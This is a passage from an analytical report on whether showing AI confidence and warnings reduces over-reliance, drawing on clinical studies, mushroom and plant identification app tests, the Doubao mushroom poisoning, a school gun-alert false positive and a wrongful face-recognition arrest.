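The histogram also affected how the pharmacists' trust in the AI changed from case to case. When the AI approved a wrong drug, trust fell further in the histogram group than in the plain group. When the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose in the plain group but fell in the histogram group. Perhaps some of those histograms showed high uncertainty, and the pharmacists trusted the AI less because of it, even though the advice was right.

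The screen showed the right answer after every case, as in some of the online labelling experiments. A working pharmacist who approves the wrong drug may never find out, and so might take longer to learn what the histograms mean.

### Confidence shown along with other help

Three other studies showed clinicians an AI's confidence or uncertainty, but none isolates the effect of the display. Each either added the display along with other information or had no comparison without it.

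In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to judge 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. Biopsies had established the right answers. The radiologists first judged each lesion alone. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced a neural network, and finally the network's label and confidence. They could change their answer after each step.

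The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% alone, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% after they also saw the label and confidence. The network was right on only about 73% of the lesions, so the radiologists gained from a system slightly less accurate than they were, and must have been somewhat selective about when to follow it. On average, each radiologist changed an answer 21 times, and 64% of those changes were right, for a net gain of about six right answers.

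All four radiologists said that the network's confidence affected their willingness to change an answer. They reported revising their first decision when the network was 70–80% confident and the heatmap looked plausible. This suggests that they used the confidence to decide when to accept the network's label, but Jungmann and colleagues never showed the label without the confidence, so the label alone might have produced the same gain. The result also doesn't show whether the confidence helped the radiologists reject wrong labels, which is a different skill from accepting right ones.

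In a much larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from moles in three stages: without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis, an explanation and a confidence level. The explanation named the features behind the diagnosis and marked them on the image. The researchers had calibrated the confidence levels with temperature scaling.

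| Help | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66.2% | Not applicable |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis, explanation and confidence | 73.2% | 67.9% |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with wrong diagnoses runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the result is compatible with a substantial increase in over-reliance but hardly with a large reduction.

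In the third stage, Chanda and colleagues also compared clinicians' reactions to the AI's high-confidence and low-confidence diagnoses. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 6.95 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. If clinicians had been using the displayed confidence to judge each diagnosis, they should have trusted the low-confidence ones less. Their confidence in their own diagnoses differed only slightly, at 7.82 when the AI's confidence was high and 7.69 when it was low.

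The clinicians may have paid more attention to the explanation, which, unlike a confidence level alone, gave them something to check against the picture. Their trust rose by 17.5% between the second and third stages, while their accuracy barely changed, so adding an explanation can make a system more convincing without making its users better at spotting mistakes.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to explain a classifier's uncertainty. A second network is trained to rebuild each picture from the classifier's features. If the rebuilt picture differs from the original, the original may be unlike the pictures the classifier was trained on. The method gives more weight to differences in the parts of the picture that influenced the label, and highlights the parts that contributed most to the uncertainty.

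Researchers showed five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells, each with the classifier's label and an uncertainty score. Six of the labels were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers concluded that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

This study can't fully test the conclusion, though it may be right. No experts saw the labels without the uncertainty scores, so the figure without scores might have been 12 of 30 or 20 of 30. The researchers also chose the pictures so that three of the six wrong labels came with low uncertainty. For those three, an expert who trusted the score would have been more likely to accept the error.

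Next, the experts saw which parts of each cell had made the classifier uncertain. This explanation tended to lower their confidence in wrong labels with high uncertainty, as intended. Results were mixed for wrong labels with low uncertainty, where the explanation raised the experts' confidence in four of 15 responses. In all four, the experts said that the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. A reasonable explanation of why a picture is difficult can therefore make a wrong label more convincing.

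### When the answer key is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know when the AI is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, uses a typical rule. It counts a response as automation bias if the AI's suggestion was incorrect and the trainee's rating or recommendation matched it. If the reference answer used to judge the AI is wrong, a trainee who correctly agreed with the AI may be counted as showing automation bias.

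Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) measured how much this matters in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, at least 28 days apart. The students' error rates are weak evidence about doctors, but researchers count errors the same way for both groups.

When using the AI, the students first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's label, a heatmap and a confidence score, and could change their answer. The score ran from 0% (both labels equally likely) to 100% (certain), so a probability of 80% appeared as 60%. A student who thought 0% meant the AI was almost certainly wrong would have misread it. The researchers didn't test how the students understood the score.

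The 50 knee X-rays came from a public collection that labelled half of them healthy and half arthritic. A radiologist and two trainees graded them without seeing those labels. They judged 23 to be unclear. Of the other 27, they judged 21 to be arthritic, including five that the collection had labelled healthy.

The students' answers stayed the same, but the share that counted as over-reliance depended heavily on the labels:

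| Labels used to score the answers | Over-reliance, as a share of all answers given with the AI |
| --- | --- |
| Public labels, all 50 X-rays | 15.6% |
| Public labels, 27 clear X-rays | 11.4% |
| Panel's labels, 27 clear X-rays | 7.8% |
| Panel's labels, unclear X-rays counted as healthy | 13.9% |
| Panel's labels, unclear X-rays counted as arthritic | 20.9% |

The drop from 11.4% to 7.8% comes entirely from the five X-rays with conflicting labels. The AI had classified three of them as arthritic, and students agreed with it 101 times. Under the panel's labels, those answers count as justified reliance instead of over-reliance. The AI had classified the other two as healthy, and 51 answers on those went from justified reliance to over-reliance. Over-reliance therefore fell by a net 50 of 1,377 answers.

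The AI's apparent benefit also depended on which labels were used for scoring. Under the public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. Most of this gain was on the 23 unclear X-rays, where the AI moved the students towards the public labels. It had been trained on labels from the same collection. On the 27 clear X-rays, scored with the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

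The panel's labels are not clearly better than the public ones. Its three members often disagreed before they discussed the X-rays. Their agreement on the full five-grade scale was 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Their grades were also higher on average than those in the public collection. The study therefore shows that two sets of expert labels can lead to different conclusions about the same people, but not which conclusion is right.

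Disputed labels are less of a problem in some of the clinician studies. In the pharmacists' task, the researchers knew which drug was in each bottle, and the studies of breast lesions and melanomas relied on biopsies. BI-RADS categories are more open to dispute, but that is unlikely to explain drops as large as those Dratsch and colleagues found.

Even with perfect labels, agreeing with a wrong AI doesn't show that the AI caused the mistake, because the person might have given the same wrong answer alone. Baltay and colleagues could check this because they had recorded each student's first diagnosis. Under the public labels, about 400 answers counted as over-reliance. After seeing the AI's output, students changed a right answer to a wrong one 59 times and a wrong answer to a right one 184 times. So at most about one in seven of the answers counted as over-reliance replaced a right answer.

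Some of the blood-cell experts who agreed with 12 wrong labels, and some of the clinicians who accepted more than 60% of the wrong skin diagnoses, may also have reached the same conclusions without the AI. If researchers record each person's answer before showing the AI's label, and then randomly show or hide its uncertainty, they can count how many correct answers become wrong after people see the label, and how many fewer do so when the uncertainty is shown.

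## What happened when warnings were given in real use?

Evidence about warnings outside experiments comes mostly from accuracy tests of identification apps and news reports of injuries, arrests and police searches. In the best-known cases, people acted on a wrong label even though a chatbot's answer, a cancelled alert or a warning in capital letters on a police report had signalled doubt before the harm occurred.

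### How often apps name the wrong mushroom

In 2026 the journal *npj Science of Food* published a test of 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 mushroom species. According to South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. iDNES.cz's *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést*, which seems to describe the same test, adds that the tools had more trouble with young, atypical or partly hidden mushrooms, which are common in a forest.

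An average over all species says little about the poisonous ones. Hodgson and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, tested three apps on 78 specimens from enquiries to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. An expert had identified each specimen. The apps got these shares right:

| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death caps |
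| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the apps (the one for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0% to 100%). The specimens date from 2020 and 2021, so current apps may do better. But the specimens came from the kind of enquiry where a wrong name matters most, so the test is more relevant to poisoning than one on random photographs.

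Some wrong names are harmless, since a forager who is told that a death cap is a destroying angel, another deadly species, will still leave it alone. In 2026, the software company Quesma separately counted the dangerous mistakes, in which a chatbot model gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible species. It showed the models 1,040 photographs from a Danish collection with expert-checked labels and asked for the five most likely species. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 64% right with its first guess. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash each gave about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms an edible species' name. Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá. Vážně byste mu věřili?* puts the figure for Grok 4.6 at 28%.

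Some deadly species were much worse than the average. Pooled over the models, the results for five of them were:

| Deadly species | Named correctly | Named as an edible species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death cap | 46% | 17% |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% |

Suppose one in 20 of the mushrooms that people photograph is poisonous, and the model gives edible names to 12% of the poisonous ones and nearly all of the edible ones. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, six of the 50 poisonous ones and about 950 edible ones then get edible names. If someone eats every mushroom with an edible name, about one in 160 of the mushrooms they eat will be poisonous. In the earlier example, where a poisoning was 1,000 times as bad as a wasted mushroom, the user should eat only if the risk was below about 1 in 1,000.

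Quesma told the models to return only a list of names, so the test excludes any warning they might have added in a normal conversation. Quesma also says that one model, Muse Spark 1.2, looks safe only because it declined to guess so often. That criticism is fair when judging botanical skill, but a declined guess is still a safe result for a forager who doesn't then ask a less cautious model.

### One name, several names or none

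Apps turn their scores into different displays. Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, describe the thresholds in the plant app Flora Incognita. It gives no name if the best score is below 0.2, and more than one if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. iNaturalist also distinguishes between a name the user can be confident in and a list of possibilities.

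In their test on wild plants in Alberta, Canada, the best score was below 0.2 on 209 of 5,291 photographs, so the lower threshold would have made the app withhold a name on about 4% of them. The app's best guess was right on about 79% of the others, which leaves more than 1,000 wrong names. Even if the best guess was wrong on all 209, the threshold would have caught only about one error in six. Showing several names may help with some of the remaining errors, but only if users take the list as a sign of doubt and don't simply pick the first name.

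Wanigasinghe and colleagues combined the scores from several views of the same plant, but this raised accuracy by only 1.7% in Flora Incognita and 6% in iNaturalist. Having flowers or fruits in the picture helped more with grasses and similar plants, but users can't photograph these before the plant has flowered.

Other apps express no doubt at all. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023), in *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications*, note that Seek returns a single suggestion. They photographed 38 species of plant in Ireland and checked whether each app's first suggestion was the right species:

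| App | Flowers | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pl@ntNet | 88% | 80% |
| Leaf Snap | 84% | 77% |
| Google Lens | 68% | 55% |
| Seek | 52% | 23% |
| Plant Snap | 36% | 17% |
| iNaturalist | 4% | 7% |

iNaturalist's result looks disastrous, but it often put a genus (a group of related species) first, and this scoring counted that as wrong. Under a second system, which gave partial credit for the right genus or family and for right names further down the list, iNaturalist averaged 6.5 points out of 8 on flowers, about the same as Seek. A ranking based on first suggestions can therefore penalise an app for being cautious. Whether a genus name protects anyone is another matter. The genus *Amanita* includes the death cap, but it also includes the grisette, an edible species that the models in Quesma's test sometimes confused with it.

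An app that gives no answer can be safer than one that gives a wrong answer. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms*, a 2026 review of snakebite apps, describes a test with 24 photographs. One app returned no result for any of them. Another identified two snakes correctly, failed to detect a snake in five photographs, suggested the wrong venomous species for seven, and labelled ten snakes non-venomous. The first app would not help someone with a snakebite, but it would not give them a reason to stay at home either, as a non-venomous label could.

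Many apps give a general notice instead of a warning about a particular picture. The App Store description of *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* includes the promise "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI" and ends with a reminder that the results are AI predictions. Another App Store app, *Mushrooms*, cautions users not to eat mushrooms identified only from a photograph. The advice is good, but it is the same for every mushroom, so like a chatbot's routine disclaimer it can't show users which labels are wrong. It also conflicts with the reason some people install the app, which is to find out whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

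Few users could spot an app's wrong labels themselves. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, laypeople in Germany identified an average of two out of 12 local fungi and judged edibility correctly for 36%.

### Doubao's edible name and its warning

In spring 2026 a person in China photographed mushrooms from a residential compound and asked Doubao, a popular chatbot, what they were. Doubao answered that they were shaggy ink caps, an edible species. The person ate the mushrooms and developed acute kidney failure, according to 星岛头条's *豆包错认鸡脾菇* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

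On 5 June Li Liang, a vice-president of Doubao's owner, Douyin Group, published the company's account, which is quoted in 第一财经's *豆包误判蘑菇导致用户中毒？* (2026). According to this account, the same answer warned that the species is extremely easy to confuse with the highly toxic green-spored parasol. It also strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild, and added that a picture alone could not completely rule out a poisonous lookalike.

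If Li's account is accurate, the screen showed the classifier's uncertainty, but the user still went ahead with the meal. This is over-reliance despite a warning. The warning was much clearer than a percentage would have been, because it identified the right kind of danger and included instructions on what to do.

The wording may still have weakened the warning. The answer began with the name of an edible species, so the user had to disregard the identification they had asked for to follow the advice. It advised against eating the mushrooms if they came from the wild, and someone who picked them between apartment blocks might have thought this didn't apply. The warning also said the toxic species causes severe gastroenteritis, which is frightening, but much less so than kidney failure. Withholding the edible name would have avoided the first problem, and an unconditional instruction not to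 eat the mushrooms would have avoided the second, but nobody knows whether either would have changed this person's mind.

The account of the warning comes from a company with an obvious interest in having given one. It is specific enough to check against the conversation, which counts slightly in its favour, but Li's post presents only selected phrases. Their order and prominence in the full answer matter a great deal, because a user is more likely to see a warning in the first line than one below three paragraphs of recipes.

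### Two poisonings after a result of "non-toxic"

In other poisonings, the user reportedly received no warning. World Journal's *「AI認證無毒」 浙江男吃野菇爆腎衰竭送ICU搶救* reports that a man named Wang from Zhuji, in eastern China, picked mushrooms near his home and uploaded a photograph to an AI tool, which classed them as non-toxic. He cooked them for lunch, and by 5 p.m. he had severe abdominal pain and diarrhoea. Doctors found acute kidney failure and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases harmful substances into the blood. He recovered after intensive care.

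Global Times reports a similar case from summer 2026. A family of three on a mountain hike picked mushrooms that closely resembled a popular edible kind. They checked the mushrooms with an identification app, got a "non-toxic" result, and ate them. All three became ill. The nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure and spent eight days in hospital before he recovered.

In both cases, the software gave a wrong label and seems to have shown no warning that it might be wrong. The boy also depended entirely on how his parents used the app. His symptoms eased after his mother made him vomit, and he went to bed without seeing a doctor. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a 2026 clinical review, warns that apps can delay treatment by falsely reassuring users. That may have happened here, although the temporary improvement in his symptoms could also explain the delay.

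The apparent contrast between these two cases and Doubao's depends on who reported each one. The reports of a "non-toxic" result trace back to patients and their families. The Doubao case also began as a report that a chatbot had misidentified a mushroom, and the warnings became widely known only when the company responded. Wang's tool may also have given a warning that he didn't remember or mention.

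Journalists' tests make this more plausible but don't prove it. World Journal describes reporters who showed five wild mushrooms to an AI on a video call. According to an expert, the AI misnamed two, but it advised against eating any of them. 温州新闻网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) describes a test in which several tools disagreed about one mushroom, but every answer included a safety notice. However, the tests may have used different software from Wang's, and asking for a mushroom's name invites more caution than asking "is this safe to cook?"

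In the reporters' video call, the tool gave two wrong names, but they were harmless because it advised against eating any of the mushrooms. Such blanket advice can protect people without good uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous mushrooms from safe ones.

### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On a Monday evening in October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, because software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Kenwood High School uses a system from a company called Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 cameras across the county's schools. The Banner, a local news outlet, gives the fullest account of what happened:

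1. Allen ate a bag of Doritos outside the school after football practice.
2. The software flagged an image of him. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at it, judged that it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it to the school district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.
3. School administrators received the alert at around 7 p.m.
4. The district's security department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon, and cancelled it.
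5. The principal, Kate Smith, didn't know about the cancellation. She told the police officer assigned to the school, who called the county police.
6. Officers arrived, pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and verified the software's mistaken detection, but the district's staff then reviewed it and corrected the error. A company spokesperson later maintained that most people would think the object looked like a gun, and blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps.

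The failure was in communicating the outcome of the second review to the person about to act. As in a medical referral, the doubtful image went to a competent reviewer, who judged it correctly. But the alert had gone to the school's administrators and the security department at the same time, so the principal could act on it before she learned the outcome of the review. A better uncertainty estimate would have helped only if it had prevented the alert from being sent.

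Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). That is true of the company's part if its only task is to pass on anything that might be a gun, but not of the whole system, which also includes a principal, a cancellation and a police response. Two county councilmen called for a review of the procedures. The superintendent replied that the district already conducted such reviews regularly, and a district spokesperson said that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff during an incident.

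Charles County, another Maryland district, uses the same software with a different procedure. Alerts go only to a security team, which checks them before involving the police. The team can also send a principal a picture and ask who the student is. The team's director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. He also described contacting parents about children who had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count a toy as a false positive. Charles County is much smaller than Baltimore County, and its record can't show that its procedure is safer. But the procedure does prevent the particular failure at Kenwood, because nobody outside the security team receives an unchecked alert.

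If the gun is real, every second the security team spends reviewing the image delays the response. Baltimore County's arrangement alerts people in the building as early as possible, which could save lives in a shooting. A sensible compromise might let a principal lock the doors on an unreviewed alert but leave the decision to call armed police to the reviewers.

### A face-recognition report that was "not a positive identification"

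Police face-recognition reports often carry an explicit caution. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's video to his driving-licence photograph. According to the New York Times, which made the case public that June, the Michigan State Police report sent to the detectives carried a warning in bold capitals that the match was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not give police probable cause for an arrest.

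The detectives also put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Her choice relied on the same footage as the software's match, so it was not independent confirmation. Face-recognition software searches for faces that resemble the one in the picture, so an innocent person it selects will tend to resemble the thief to a human viewer too. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

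The caution called for further investigation by detectives but did not specify what would count as independent evidence. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addressed this gap with binding rules. The city's police now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they can make an arrest based on a face-recognition match or a line-up that follows directly from one.

There have been other cases like Williams's. The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after face-recognition matches without independent evidence, usually against their own policies. Written cautions therefore often fail to control what officers do, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody had comparable records of the matches that officers checked properly or abandoned.

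A face-recognition caution appears on every report, whether the match is strong or weak, so a detective can't use it to decide which matches to doubt. The notice in a mushroom app has the same limitation. The caution can work only as a rule about what to do next, and detectives are more likely to follow that rule if a prosecutor or judge refuses to proceed without the evidence it requires.

### People who heed a warning leave no report

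These cases don't show that warnings usually fail. Suppose an app warns people in two towns about poisonous mushrooms. In the first town, 10,000 people see the warning and 9,900 throw the mushroom away. In the second, 200 people see it and 100 throw the mushroom away. In each town, 100 people eat a poisonous mushroom despite the warning, which might lead to the same five newspaper stories. But the warning worked at most 99% of the time in the first town and at most 50% in the second.

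Some people who saw a warning would have thrown the mushroom away without it, so even a complete list of everyone who saw a warning and stayed healthy would overstate the warning's effect.

News outlets occasionally report a success. 温州新闻网 reported that a woman in Hong Kong found an unfamiliar small crab in a cooked seafood dish and threw out the whole dish after an AI tool identified the crab as a highly toxic species. The tool gave a confident label rather than an uncertainty estimate, and the woman was suspicious before she asked. Nobody ate the crab, so there was no illness to confirm the identification. The story might have received little attention without the contrast to Wang's poisoning.

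Counts of poisonings have a similar problem. ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI* reports that the Czech poison centre handled 546 consultations about mushrooms in September and October of one year, up from 326 in the same months a year earlier. The article connects the 67% rise with the use of AI. It also mentions a patient who ate a death cap after an app recommended it as edible.

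But the centre had recorded no serious death cap poisoning that season. The Prague hospital that treated the patient had admitted about five people a year with poisoning that severe in previous autumns, and had so far admitted none that year. The extra calls could come from a good year for mushrooms, bad advice from apps, or people worrying sooner and ringing for help. If some people rang because an app mentioned a poisonous lookalike, the rise in calls would be partly a sign of success. In Victoria, nearly half of the more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025 involved children under five, so bad advice from apps presumably didn't cause those calls.

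Incident databases are another step removed from the events they describe. The OECD's entry *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* has an AI-generated summary of the Doubao case, which states as fact that the user ate the mushroom despite explicit warnings and attributes the harm to the user's blind trust. Anyone counting such entries would record this case as a failed warning, although the evidence that a warning was given is a statement by the company's vice-president.

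Poison centres could remove some of this uncertainty by asking every caller whether they had used an app, which one, and what it had shown, and by keeping any screenshot. These records would settle whether Wang's tool really gave an unqualified "non-toxic", but they still wouldn't count the people who never needed to call.

### How to measure a warning's success rate

The missing numbers on gun alerts may already exist. A school district with software like Omnilert's could record every alert, when reviewers cancelled it, who had seen it by then, and whether police responded. It could then publish the share of cancelled alerts that still led to a search. Police departments could likewise count the face-recognition matches that led to an arrest and record what other evidence officers had at the time.

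Measuring how people respond to warnings about mushrooms would take an experiment, because no institution observes what they do at home. Researchers could randomly assign an app's users to one of two displays. One might give the most likely name followed by a warning, as Doubao reportedly did. The other might withhold the name whenever a poisonous lookalike is plausible and tell the user not to eat the mushroom. Neither display would call a mushroom edible without qualification, since it would be unethical to show people a display the researchers believed to be dangerous.

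The app would ask users whether they planned to eat the mushroom, both before and after showing them a result. Before the result, it would also ask for photographs of the cap, gills and base, and where possible for the specimen itself. Mycologists who didn't know which display the user had seen would then identify the mushroom. The main outcome would be the share of people with a poisonous mushroom who still intended to eat it after seeing the display. Researchers would compare this share between the groups to measure how much better one display worked. They could also compare users' answers before and after the display to estimate how well a warning works compared with no warning, though some people might have changed their minds anyway.

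The experts would have to immediately contact anyone who had a deadly mushroom, so the study would mostly measure decisions rather than poisonings. Decisions are a weaker outcome than poisonings, but much closer to harm than the number of correct labels in an online experiment. The researchers would also need to count the edible mushrooms that people threw away, because a display that labeled every mushroom unsafe would prevent every poisoning if people obeyed it. They probably wouldn't obey it for long, so the researchers would need to follow the same users over a whole season to see whether they began to ignore the warnings.

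Suppose 2% of people with a poisonous mushroom still decide to eat it after one display, and 1% after the other. A trial would need about 2,300 people with poisonous mushrooms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one photographed mushroom in 20 is poisonous, each group would need about 46,000 users. Large apps have enough users for this. Pl@ntNet, for example, already had more than 10 million downloads from Google's store in 2021, according to Campbell and colleagues. Finding out what users did would be harder, because people who ignore warnings may also ignore follow-up questions. The study would miss those people unless it could check their hospital or poison-centre records.
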